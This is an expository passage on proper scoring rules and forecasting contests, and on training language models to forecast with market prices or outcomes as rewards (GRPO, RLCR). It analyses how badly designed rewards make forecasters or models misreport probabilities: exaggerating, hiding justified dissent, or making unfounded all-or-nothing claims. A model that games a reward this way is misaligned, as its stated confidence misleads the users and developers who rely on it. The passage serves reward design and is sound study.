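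Counting only some outcomes is the same as multiplying the score by a weight, with 1 for the outcomes that count and 0 for the rest. To see what any such weight does, let p(y) be the forecaster's belief in outcome y, S(r, y) a proper score for the report r, and w(y) the weight. The forecaster's expected score is

Σ p(y) w(y) S(r, y) = W × Σ q(y) S(r, y),

where W = Σ w(y) p(y) and q(y) = w(y) p(y)/W.

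The values of q add up to 1, so q is a probability distribution, and W does not depend on the report. The forecaster therefore has the same incentives as someone who believes q and receives the ordinary proper score. A proper score is best when the report equals the belief, so the best report is q, which is proportional to weight times belief. Lerch and colleagues credit this result to a 2011 paper by Gneiting and Ranjan. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) refers to a 1982 proof by Lindley.

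An organiser who wants to encourage bold calls might divide each score by the consensus probability of the actual winner. If the consensus gives the outsider 10%, the score is multiplied by 10 when the outsider wins and by 1.11 when the favourite wins. For a forecaster who believes the outsider has a 30% chance, weight times belief is 0.3 × 10 = 3 for the outsider and 0.7 × 1.11 = 0.78 for the favourite. The forecaster maximises their expected score by reporting 3/3.78, or 79%, for the outsider. With the weighted log score, that report averages −1.92, compared with −3.89 for an honest 30%.

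The weights multiply the forecaster's odds on the outsider by 9, which cancels the consensus odds of 1 to 9. Someone who agrees with the consensus therefore does best by reporting 50%, and anyone who gives the outsider even slightly more than 10% does best by reporting that it is the more likely winner. The organiser meant to reward dissent, but these weights reward reckless contrarianism. A training set that contains only questions the majority got wrong applies the same kind of weighting, because it gives zero weight to every question the majority got right.

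Weights can also enter a scheme unnoticed. *Time preference effects in forecasting* considers forecasters who value later rewards less than earlier ones. If the outcome affects when the reward arrives, their impatience acts as a weight. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance, and the reward will come later if the event does not happen, which makes it worth 10% less. The forecaster's best report is then 32% rather than 30%.

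When forecasters know how an organiser will select cases, they can exploit the selection. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency testing whether a costlier system forecasts heavy rain (at least 20 mm in an hour) better than a cheap automated one. If the agency scores only hours when that much rain fell, the costlier system's maintainers should always forecast as though heavy rain were certain. If the agency also scores every hour for which either system forecast 20 mm, the maintainers can often do better by forecasting 19.9 mm, because the hour then counts only if heavy rain falls, when a high forecast looks good.

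Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by forecast rather than by outcome. For example, an evaluator could collect every question on which a forecaster gave the outsider at least 30%, whoever won. This is a sound way to check forecasts that people made without knowing about the test, but Taggart shows that it is less safe when the rule is announced in advance. If the agency scores only the hours for which the cheap system forecasts at least 20 mm, the system's developers can avoid the comparison by capping their forecasts at 19.9 mm.

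A scoring rule can emphasise certain outcomes and still reward honesty. Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, apply the weight to the forecast as well as to the score. In the example, the forecaster reports 30%, the organiser uses the same weights to convert it to 79%, and then applies the weighted log score to the 79%. The honest report now averages −1.92. Copying the consensus averages −2.62, and reporting 79% averages −2.87 because the organiser converts it to 97%.

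This repair cannot distinguish between forecasters if the favourite's weight is zero. The organiser then converts every report above zero to 100% for the outsider, and all forecasters get the same score. The organiser therefore cannot tell who gave the outsider a sensible probability by looking only at the questions it won. Holzmann and Klar restore this information by adding a second proper score for the probability of the selected outcomes, and this score also counts the cases where those outcomes did not occur.

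Taggart offers a similar fix for forecasts of a single number. He splits the squared error into two parts, one emphasising values below a threshold and the other values above it. A forecaster still does best on each part by honestly reporting the average they expect. Suppose the threshold for heavy rain is 20 mm, the forecast is 30 mm and only 10 mm falls. The squared error is 400, of which 300 comes from the heavy-rain part. An agency that looked only at hours with heavy rain would not have counted this false alarm.

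In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, properly weighted scores again ranked the informed forecaster above the extremist, but they had little advantage over the ordinary log score in statistical tests of which forecast was better. Holzmann and Klar reply that weighting helps when a forecast is good in the region that matters and poor elsewhere. This advantage largely disappears when there are only two possible answers, because the outsider's probability also fixes the favourite's.

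### One prize for the best score

An organiser might use an ordinary proper score for every question and give a prize to the forecaster with the best total. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains why this brings the problem back. Only the best total wins the prize, and the report that maximises a forecaster's average score does not necessarily maximise their chance of winning.

Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two forecasters, one who thinks an event is 80% likely and one who thinks it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first forecaster gets the better score only if the event does not happen, which they think is 20% likely. If the first forecaster instead reports anything above 90%, they win if the event happens, which they think is 80% likely.

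In the running example, this incentive suppresses justified dissent. Suppose a forecaster who gives the outsider a 30% chance competes against one rival, who reports the consensus of 10%. The honest report wins only when the outsider does, so it has a 30% chance of the prize. Reporting 9% instead raises that chance to 70%, because it wins whenever the favourite does. The forecaster does best by hiding a well-founded doubt and reporting slightly more confidence in the favourite than the consensus.

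A crowded contest can have the opposite effect. Suppose 11 contestants all believe that the outsider has a 10% chance. If they all report that the favourite is certain to win, and ties are broken at random, each has a 90%/11, or about 8%, chance of winning the contest. A contestant who switches to the outsider alone wins 10% of the time. Contestants can therefore improve their chances by backing the outsider without any evidence in its favour.

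*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) proves a general version for pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises and nobody can gain by changing only their own report. If the number of contestants exceeds one divided by the probability of the least likely outcome, then in every pure equilibrium each forecaster reports only probabilities of 0 or 1, and every possible outcome has at least one backer. Someone will therefore have predicted the actual outcome with apparent certainty, even though all the contestants had the same information. A contest with ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 possible sets of results, so the theorem requires more than 1,024 contestants.

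Real forecasters usually care about accuracy as well as rank. Witkowski and colleagues describe a 2007 model by Lichtendahl and Winkler in which two forecasters each want both a good proper score and a bonus for beating the other. The forecasters typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. According to CXO Advisory, an investment-research site, the model also implies that more competitive forecasters exaggerate more, and that people using the forecasts can compensate by moving them toward 50%. Doing this well requires knowing how competitive each forecaster is, and the adjustment cannot recover differences in belief between forecasters who have all reported 0 or 1.

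Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, openly described such a strategy. Contestants had to predict the results of the American college basketball tournament, and the top five won prizes. Landgraf modelled each team's chance of winning each game and what the other contestants would submit. He then searched for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize". Witkowski and colleagues point out that this harms the organiser because contestants do not aim for accuracy and spend effort predicting each other that they could have spent predicting the games.

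Changing the scoring formula cannot solve the problem as long as the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. Witkowski and colleagues prove this by counting. With one yes-or-no event and the rivals' reports fixed, a report can win always, never, only if the event happens, or only if it doesn't. There are only these four possibilities but infinitely many probabilities to report, so some different reports must win in exactly the same cases. Someone who believes one of them has the same chance of winning if they submit another. The argument also holds for more events, because the number of possibilities is still finite.

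Even a long contest may not make honesty the best strategy, because luck can average out slowly. *Who has the best probabilities?* shows that a forecaster whose probabilities are off by 10 percentage points has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. These figures fit events with a true probability of 50%. A forecaster who reports 60% on each loses an average of only 0.01 per question on the Brier score, while luck moves the difference between the two forecasters' scores by about 0.10 per question in either direction.

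In the running example, skill becomes apparent sooner. If the outsider's real chance is 30% and the consensus is 10%, a forecaster who honestly reports 30% scores worse than the consensus on 70% of questions. The honest forecaster has the worse total score about 15% of the time over ten independent questions, and only about 1% of the time over 100. A developer who compared a model with the consensus on only a few questions could easily punish justified dissent.

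Even a very long contest does not guarantee honest reports. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, studied a contest in which one forecaster knows which answer to each question has a 90% chance, while the others know nothing and report 50%. If the contest has at least 32 questions, the informed forecaster does better by reporting 70% on every question than by reporting close to 90%.

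The leader reports 70% instead of 90% to avoid an unlucky defeat. A leader who reports 90% falls behind if more than 30% of the likely answers turn out wrong, while one who reports 70% falls behind only if more than 40% do. Over 32 questions, reporting 70% lowers the chance of defeat from about 8 in 10,000 to about 5 in a million. The gain is tiny, but a contestant who cares only about the prize will understate every belief by 20 points to get it.

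Monroe and colleagues also identify when a single prize does little harm. Two contestants will report roughly what they believe if both have a chance of winning and each is unsure enough about the other's reports and the outcomes. The researchers expect these conditions to hold in contests with a moderate number of questions, since a long contest separates strong forecasters from weak ones and leaves the weak ones with no chance of winning.

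### Subtracting the consensus's score

An organiser can avoid these incentives by paying every forecaster in proportion to a proper score, but this also rewards people who merely copy the consensus. Subtracting the consensus's score removes that payment. With the log score, the consensus-relative score is ln(report/consensus), where the two terms are the forecaster's and the consensus's probabilities for the correct answer. The table shows this score for the running example, where the consensus probability for the outsider is 10%. The last three columns show the average score for different real chances that the outsider is correct.

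| Report for the outsider | Outsider correct | Favourite correct | Average, chance 10% | Average, chance 30% | Average, chance 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (copying) | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | +1.10 | −0.25 | −0.12 | **+0.154** | +0.56 |
| 60% | +1.79 | −0.81 | −0.55 | −0.03 | **+0.75** |
| 79% | +2.07 | −1.48 | −1.12 | −0.41 | +0.65 |

A forecaster who believes the outsider has a 30% chance of being correct expects to score 0.154 by reporting 30%, zero by copying the consensus, and −0.41 by reporting the 79% that inverse-consensus weights encouraged. Reporting 30% gains 1.10 when the outsider is correct and loses 0.25 when it is not. The large gain from a surprising success does not make gambling worthwhile, because losses on the other questions offset it. If the consensus probability was right, a forecaster who reports 30% loses 0.12 per question on average.

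Subtracting an amount C(y) preserves honesty because the forecaster cannot change that amount, though it may depend on the outcome and on other people's reports. The expected payment is the expected value of S(r, y) minus the expected value of C(y). Only the first term depends on the report r, so the best report is the same as without subtraction. An outcome-dependent weight multiplies S(r, y), which the forecaster does control. The same improvement in score then raises the payment more under some outcomes than others, so the forecaster benefits from giving up accuracy where the weight is low to score better where it is high.

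Dividing scores has the same effect as multiplying them, and can distort reports in either direction. Suppose an organiser divides each forecaster's Brier score by the consensus's Brier score on the same question, perhaps to allow for difficulty. The consensus's score is 0.81 if the outsider wins and 0.01 if the favourite does. Errors therefore count 81 times as much when the favourite wins, and a forecaster who gives the outsider a 30% chance gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.5%. This rule almost eliminates honest dissent, whereas dividing by the consensus's probability rewarded exaggerated dissent.

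Witkowski and colleagues give another example, in which a lottery awards a prize and each forecaster's chance of winning equals their share of the total score. They use one minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. One forecaster believes an event has a 50% chance of happening, and a rival reports 100%. If the event does not happen, the rival scores zero, and the first forecaster is certain to win with any report below 100%. The first forecaster can therefore improve their chance of winning by reporting more than 50%, which raises their score if the event happens. They win with probability 5/7, or 71%, if they honestly report 50%, and with probability 73/98, or 74%, if they report 80%.

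The organiser must also keep a forecaster's own report out of the consensus forecast. Suppose the benchmark is the average of the forecaster's report and the other forecasters' 10%. A bold report then improves the benchmark as well as the forecaster's own score. Under the Brier score, someone who believes the probability is 30% would do best by reporting about 23%.

Kilgour and Gerchak's competitive scoring rule, which Witkowski and colleagues build on, pays each forecaster their own proper score minus the average score of all the others. These payments sum to zero, so the organiser needs no prize money. Robin Hanson's market scoring rule applies the same idea to forecasters who report one after another. Each forecaster may replace the current probability, and receives the score of the new probability minus the score of the old one.

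Suppose one forecaster moves the outsider from 10% to 30%, and a second moves it from 30% to 60%. If the outsider wins, the first earns ln 3, or 1.10, and the second earns ln 2, or 0.69. Together they earn ln 6, the same as a single forecaster would earn for moving it from 10% to 60%. The organiser therefore pays only for the total improvement, and can lose at most ln 10, or 2.30, if the outsider wins. Honest reporting is best for a forecaster who moves the probability once, but one who can return later may gain by first misleading the others.

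Subtracting the same amount from everyone's score leaves the ranking unchanged, so in a contest with one prize, whoever had the best raw score still wins. Witkowski and colleagues therefore use a lottery called the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. Each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of winning. ELF raises or lowers that chance by 1/n times the difference between the forecaster's score and the average score of the others. The chances add up to 1, and they cannot be negative because ELF requires scores between 0 and 1. One minus the Brier score meets this requirement, but the log score doesn't because it has no lower limit.

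If the honest dissenter in the example competes against the consensus, ELF gives the dissenter a 66% chance of the prize when the outsider wins and a 46% chance when the favourite wins. The dissenter believes the outsider has a 30% chance, so the expected chance of the prize is 52%. Copying the consensus would give 50%, and reporting 79% would give about 40%. Honesty is the best strategy whatever the rival does, but the better forecaster has only a small advantage. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no method that makes honesty the best strategy for two forecasters and one event can favour the more accurate one more strongly.

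One proposal for many independent events is to hold a lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches certainty as the number of events grows, though sometimes slowly. With a 52% chance on each question, the honest dissenter would need about 1,700 questions to have a 95% chance of the prize. If everyone reported honestly, adding up Brier scores would give the same chance after about 60. The organiser gives up much of the information in the scores so that forecasters have no reason to distort their reports.

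This sacrifice is necessary only when there is a single indivisible prize. An organiser who can pay everyone, or a developer whose training method maximises average reward, can use the consensus-relative score directly.

### Whether exaggeration can help a crowd

Some exaggeration may be useful if the organiser cares only about the average of many forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and co-authors in which forecasters have both shared public information and private information. In that model, a simple average of strategically distorted forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones.

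Every honest forecast includes the same public information, so a simple average gives too little weight to what each person knows privately. Suppose the 10% consensus is public, and two forecasters each find independent evidence that raises the outsider's chance to 30%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by about 3.9, so the two together raise the chance to 62%. The honest reports still average 30%, which is 32 points too low. If both forecasters had exaggerated to 79%, the average would have been only 17 points too high.

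The benefit depends on the forecasters having independent evidence. If both had read the same article, 30% would be correct, and the exaggerated average would be 49 points too high. Exaggeration can also go in the wrong direction. In the contest against a rival at 10%, a forecaster who believed 30% did best by reporting 9%, and averaging reports like that would completely hide the private evidence.

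An organiser can get the same benefit from honest forecasts by combining them differently. Witkowski and colleagues point to methods that average the forecasts and then push the result away from 50%, or that combine them on a scale based on odds. They report that these methods can make use of truthful forecasts and consistently outperform simple averaging in practice. The organiser can choose the size of the adjustment from past results, without guessing how much each forecaster has exaggerated. Someone who relies on a single forecaster or model has no crowd average that exaggeration could improve.

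## Language models trained to forecast events

A developer training a language model to forecast doesn't have to award just one prize, so a proper score can serve directly as the reward. The developer still has to choose what to score forecasts against, such as the actual outcome or the price on a prediction market. On markets like Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 10 cents implies a probability of about 10%.

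### Two targets for the same forecast

Suppose the market prices the outsider at 10% and the model's evidence correctly supports 30%. When forecasts are scored against outcomes, reporting 30% beats copying the market by 0.04 Brier points on average. Scoring by squared distance from the market price instead favors copying by the same amount, because copying has no loss and reporting 30% has a loss of (0.30 − 0.10)², or 0.04.

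Scoring forecasts against the price instead of the outcome does remove the luck of single events. With outcome scoring, the honest report's average advantage reaches twice the standard error only after about 84 independent questions, or about 800 if the evidence supported only 15%. With price scoring, copying the price scores better than the honest report by exactly 0.04 every time, so a model can learn from far fewer questions.

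A model trained to predict market prices without seeing them does best by reporting the average price of questions that look alike to it. If traders know everything the model knows and price contracts correctly, this average is also the right probability. For example, half of these questions might trade at 5% and half at 55%, and the outsider would win 30% of them overall. But if they all trade at 10% because traders have missed something the model noticed, the model learns to report 10% even though the outsider wins 30% of the time. Training on prices is therefore safe when the model has no good reason to disagree with traders, but it removes the reward for disagreeing when the model does have one.

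### Training on prices

Levy (2025) argues in an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, that prices are the better target. Levy first tested the effect of noisy targets by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic problems. The answers were between 25 and 75, and each was treated as a percentage probability. The model gave the correct answer about 75% of the time when rewarded for closeness to that answer, and about 65% of the time when the target was instead randomly set to 100, with the probability given by the answer, or to 0 otherwise. Rewarding only correct formatting produced about 67.5%, slightly better than the random targets.

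Levy's main experiment used the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume, each with a short AI-written summary of relevant news. Levy trained small Qwen 2.5 models with GRPO to match the current market price. The reward was the average log score a forecast would earn if the price were the true probability. Training raised this score from −1.66 to −0.42 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from −0.98 to −0.31 for the 3-billion one, and from −1.00 to −0.41 for the 7-billion one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, scored −0.62. With longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the trained models did.

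The experiment scored forecasts against current market prices rather than outcomes, so it can't show whether a model beat the market or whether any departure from the price was justified. The best forecast under this score is the price itself. At a price of 10%, reporting 10% scores −0.33 and reporting 30% scores −0.44, even if the outsider really wins 30% of the time.

One of Levy's examples shows why the market price can still be a useful training target. The question was whether Israel or Iran would break their ceasefire by a certain date. The news summary wrongly concluded that this had already happened, and a trained model answered 100% when the contract was trading at 0.6%. The model disagreed with the market because of a bad source, and training it to match the price would penalise that disagreement even if the ceasefire happened to break by the deadline.

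*We should be scaling RL on forecasting*, a later LessWrong post that appears to be by Levy, switches from training on market prices to training on real outcomes. It says that training on the prices of busy markets quickly improves forecasts on similar questions but generalises poorly to others. The post suggests that people discuss these questions so much online that the model learns to find someone else's forecast instead of reasoning for itself. If so, a model trained on prices learns to rely on the published consensus and has little to go on when there isn't one.

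### Training on outcomes

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the Brier score as its reward. The training set contained 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles. The model saw each question once, in date order, with headlines from before the forecast date. The table gives results on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. Each of the trained model's forecasts combines seven samples. OpenAI's o1 is a reasoning model.

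| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | **0.151** | **0.043** |

Levy wrote that an early version of this work did not beat larger models, and mainly blamed noise in the outcomes. In the published version, the trained model is significantly more accurate than o1, but still much less accurate than the market.

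Later models trained on outcomes improved by similar or larger amounts. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used the log score to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,120 questions. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the trained model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, while a Qwen3 model seven times larger scored 0.211. The median of seven forecasts from the untrained model scored 0.239, so most of the gain did not come from averaging out random variation.

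Models can also learn from questions that list no possible answers. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generates such questions from daily news, and its 8-billion-parameter model forecasts as well as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *FutureWorld* (2026) generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's forecasts and updates the model once the events resolve. The answers can't leak into the model's evidence because nobody knows them when it makes its forecasts.

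Outcome training can also make a model's forecasts differ from other models' in ways that improve a combined forecast. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the leading general-purpose models. The best mixture of five forecasts used two from this model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Removing the trained model lowered the mixture's score more than removing any other model except Grok 4. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made similar forecasts, and each added little to the other.

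Outcome training does not always work, however. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) rewarded a model for predicting the winner of American football games from the state of play, but noise in the outcomes corrupted its written reasoning. They replaced each outcome with the win rate from similar states in past games. They also prevented the reward from altering the reasoning, either by having the model answer without reasoning or by excluding the reasoning from the update. With these changes, a 7-billion-parameter model that answered directly became as well calibrated as the betting market.

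Using the win rate in similar past games as the training target removes much of the noise without copying the betting market's odds. If the outsider won 30% of those games, the model learns to predict 30% even when bettors say 10%. But the target reflects only the factors used to decide which games are similar. If an injury raises the outsider's chance to 60% and the records don't include injuries, the model still learns to predict 30%. Singh and colleagues attribute the betting market's small remaining advantage to live information of this kind.

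### How GRPO can spoil a proper score

A proper reward can fail if the training algorithm changes it. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation is a problem because that standard deviation depends on the outcome.

Suppose the outsider's true chance is 30%, and half of the model's samples report 20% and half report 40%. Both reports are off by 10 percentage points, so training should favour neither. If the outsider wins, their Brier losses are 0.64 and 0.36, each 0.14 from the average. If the favourite wins, the losses are 0.04 and 0.16, each 0.06 from the average. Without the division, the 20% report has an average advantage of 0.7 × 0.06 − 0.3 × 0.14, which is zero.

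With the division, every advantage becomes +1 or −1. The 20% report now averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and the 40% report averages −0.4. The division discards the size of each error, so the advantage depends only on which report came closer to the outcome.

The distortion then compounds. Dividing by a spread that depends on the outcome weights the score by outcome, so the best report is no longer the honest one. When the samples lie close together around a report r, the odds of the new best report are the true odds multiplied by the odds of r. If the true chance is 30% and the samples centre on 30%, the best report is about 15%. Once the samples centre on 15%, the best report falls to about 7%, and then to about 3%. If the true chance is 60% and the samples start there, the best report rises to 69%, then 77%, then 84%. This formula holds for both the Brier and log scores.

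Bereket and Leskovec (2025) identified this problem in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* and tested it with the log score. Their first experiment used 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own fixed chance of "yes". In the second, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model predicted whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in cells, and its predictions were compared with real laboratory results.

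| Training method | Calibration error, artificial | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, artificial | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

On the artificial questions, the model trained with standard GRPO learned to report 1%, the lowest available value, for every category with a true chance below 50%, and 99% for every category above it. It would therefore report 1% for an outsider with either a 10% or a 30% chance, and 99% for an outsider with a 60% chance. Standard GRPO suppresses justified dissent when the outsider has a 30% chance and rewards overconfidence when it has a 60% chance. Accuracy hardly changes because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem.

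The Polymarket experiments by Turtel and colleagues show the same pattern. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were within 10 points of 0% or 100%, compared with 7.9% without the division. But without it, some answers contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Adding training data and penalizing such text reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

In a note added to the thesis in October 2026, Levy regrets keeping the division and says it weakens the results of the outcome-based experiments. The division may explain why random outcomes did so badly in the arithmetic test, where the model had to give answers between 25 and 75. It less convincingly explains why Levy's models trained on the outcomes of real events ended up reporting 50% for every question, because the division usually pushes forecasts toward the extremes. Noisy outcomes or poor evidence could also have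 caused that failure. The thesis therefore does not settle whether prices are a better target than outcomes under a sound training method.

### Whether models are right to depart from the price

A developer can check a model's departures from market prices by collecting all the questions on which the market gives an outsider a 10% chance and the model gives it 30%. The model's forecasts have a better Brier score than the prices if the outsider wins more than 20% of these questions, because the true chance is then closer to 30% than to 10%. But if a share costs 11 cents including fees, buying it is profitable on average whenever the outsider wins more than 11% of the time. At a 15% win rate, buying makes money even though the market's probability is more accurate.

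The model that Turtel and colleagues trained had a worse Brier score than Polymarket, but in a simulation where it bet one share on every question, it made a profit of $52 on bets costing $433. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. On questions priced near 0% or 100%, its bets did no better than chance. So the model's forecasts contained useful information that the market's prices lacked, but the experiment gives no good evidence that the model could identify outcomes priced at 10% that should have been priced at 30%.

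One-share bets also don't penalise overconfidence. If the outsider's real chance is 30%, a model that reports 90% buys the same share as one that reports 30%, and both gain 19 cents on average. Their average Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.57 for the overconfident model and 0.21 for the accurate one.

Stakes that depend on the stated probability can fix this. Suppose a trader divides all its money between the two contracts in proportion to its report, with no fees. A trader who reports 30% triples its money if the outsider wins and keeps 78% of it otherwise. The logarithm of that multiple is the consensus-relative log score, so honest reporting gives the fastest long-run growth. But the highest average profit comes from putting everything on the outsider, which triples the money on average but loses all of it 70% of the time. A developer who used average trading profit as the reward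 would therefore train a model to make all-or-nothing bets.

Live trading results depend on more than forecasting skill. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six general-purpose models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their starting capital. On Polymarket, where they could choose from the whole market, they lost only 1.1% on average over the last four weeks, though this average includes one model that made no trades.

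Profit is arguably a stricter test than accuracy, because a trader earns it only by being right where the crowd is wrong. By that reasoning, the models' losses on Kalshi are evidence against their forecasts where they differed from the market price. But a trader can also lose money on accurate forecasts by paying the gap between buying and selling prices, staking too much or selling at the wrong time. One win on a contract bought at 20 cents proves little, since such contracts should win a fifth of the time even when the price is correct.

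Win rate is a worse guide than profit. On Polymarket, xAI's Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions and lost 1.85%, while Zhipu's GLM-4.7 won only 10.5% and lost 0.09%. A trader who buys favourites at 90 cents has to win nine times in ten to break even. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that the M6 forecasting competition had also shown that predictive skill and profitable decisions are different things.

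Direct comparisons of probabilities mostly favour the market. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, about questions from the play-money market Manifold. The models could not search for news, but they were substantially less accurate than the market even when Douven used its price from the date each model's training data ended. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), which used 126 Polymarket questions, 45% of the market's forecasts were above 80%, and 95% of those were correct. Among forecasts of 70% or more, an agent trained with rewards from a scoring rubric was about as accurate as the market.

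A model may also match the market's calibration partly by copying its price. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small open model to search for evidence before forecasting. Training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 when it worked from evidence. In separate runs where it saw the market price, the error was 0.099 before training and 0.065 after. The model's advantage over other models was concentrated on questions priced between 30% and 70%, much like the profits in the earlier trading simulation.

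According to Thinking Machines, Mantic's AI forecasting system beat the Metaculus community's combined forecast and most professional forecasters in a fall 2025 tournament, before Mantic had trained any model for the task. But *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* (2026) reports that professionals were still ahead of individual AI forecasters in Metaculus's comparisons as of May 2026.

A model that is no more accurate than the market can also improve the market's forecast when the two are combined. If the market price is 10%, the model's forecast is 50% and the true chance is 30%, both are off by 20 points, but their average is exactly right. A developer should therefore test whether combining the model's forecast with the market price beats the price alone, as well as which of the two scores better.

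### Rewarding improvement over the market

No 2026 study appears to train a model directly on its improvement over the market's score. *TimeSeek* (2026), which tests AI forecasters on prediction markets, lists reinforcement learning on market outcomes as future work. It also proposes training a model to choose between making a forecast, searching further and deferring. Deferring could help if models outperform the market on uncertain questions but not when the market is confident.

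Subtracting the market's score keeps honest reporting optimal, but it wouldn't change training under GRPO. The market score is the same for every sample on a question, so subtracting it changes each reward and the group's average by the same amount. The advantages stay the same, whether or not they are divided by the standard deviation. A model trained with GRPO on outcomes therefore already learns as if its reward were improvement over the market.

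Subtracting the market's Brier loss from the forecaster's could help an algorithm such as PPO, which estimates the expected reward before the outcome is known. When the market gives an outsider a 10% chance and a forecaster gives it 15%, the forecaster's Brier loss is 0.72 if the outsider wins and 0.02 if the favourite does. Relative to the market, the forecaster gains about 0.09 in the first case and loses about 0.01 in the second. The subtraction reduces the swing caused by luck from 0.70 to 0.10, and the report with the best expected score stays the same.

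The reward must also fall when the model does worse than the market. Suppose a developer rewards any improvement in Brier score over the market and gives zero otherwise. A model that agrees with the 10% price receives nothing. If it claims that the outsider is certain to win, it receives 0.81 one time in ten, an average of 0.081. Claiming that the favourite is certain to win yields an average of only 0.009, so the model does best by claiming, without evidence, that the outsider is certain to win.

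## Models that answer and state their confidence

A forecasting model is told the possible outcomes and only has to supply probabilities. On most questions a model must first find an answer, so a developer has to reward the answer and the confidence together. Damani and colleagues do this with Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons, gives one answer, discusses what could be wrong with it and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Correctness counts as 1 or 0, and the Brier score of the confidence is subtracted from it:

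reward = correctness − (q − correctness)².

### What an honest model expects to earn

If an answer has a chance p of being correct, its expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero when the model reports its true belief, so its expected reward is p². In the running example, the model gives the outsider a 30% chance, so the expected reward is 0.7², or 0.49, for naming the favourite and 0.3², or 0.09, for naming the outsider. If the evidence instead puts the outsider's chance at 60%, the expected reward is 0.16 for the favourite and 0.36 for the outsider, so the model should name the outsider. The table shows the reward for several combinations of answer and confidence.

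| Answer and stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average, outsider's chance 30% | Average, outsider's chance 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite, 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 | −0.09 |
| Favourite, 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | **0.49** | 0.07 |
| Outsider, 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Outsider, 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 | **0.36** |
| Outsider, 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 | 0.27 |

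A model with justified doubts gains 0.04 by naming the favourite with 70% confidence instead of copying the consensus at 90%. The gain is the same under the plain Brier score, but zero under the 1-or-0 reward. A reckless model that names the outsider with 90% confidence when its chance is 30% scores 0.76 less than it would with the best choice.

RLCR gives no extra reward for a surprising correct answer, because its formula does not include the consensus. A correct answer stated with 60% confidence receives 0.84 whether its consensus probability was 10% or 90%. The model should therefore disagree with the consensus only when a low-prior answer is its best guess, as under the 1-or-0 reward.

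The square also shifts the model's incentive to improve from questions it rarely gets right to questions it usually gets right. Raising an answer's chance of being right by 10 percentage points always adds 0.10 to the expected 1-or-0 reward. Under RLCR, going from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03, while going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17.

### Why the log score can favour a wrong answer

Subtracting a confidence penalty could tempt a model to give an answer it knows is wrong, state zero confidence and collect a perfect calibration score. Damani and colleagues prove that this never pays with the Brier score. Let λ be the points for a correct answer and S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) the losses for stating confidence p when the answer is right and wrong. An honest model always does at least as well with a likelier answer if and only if

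S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

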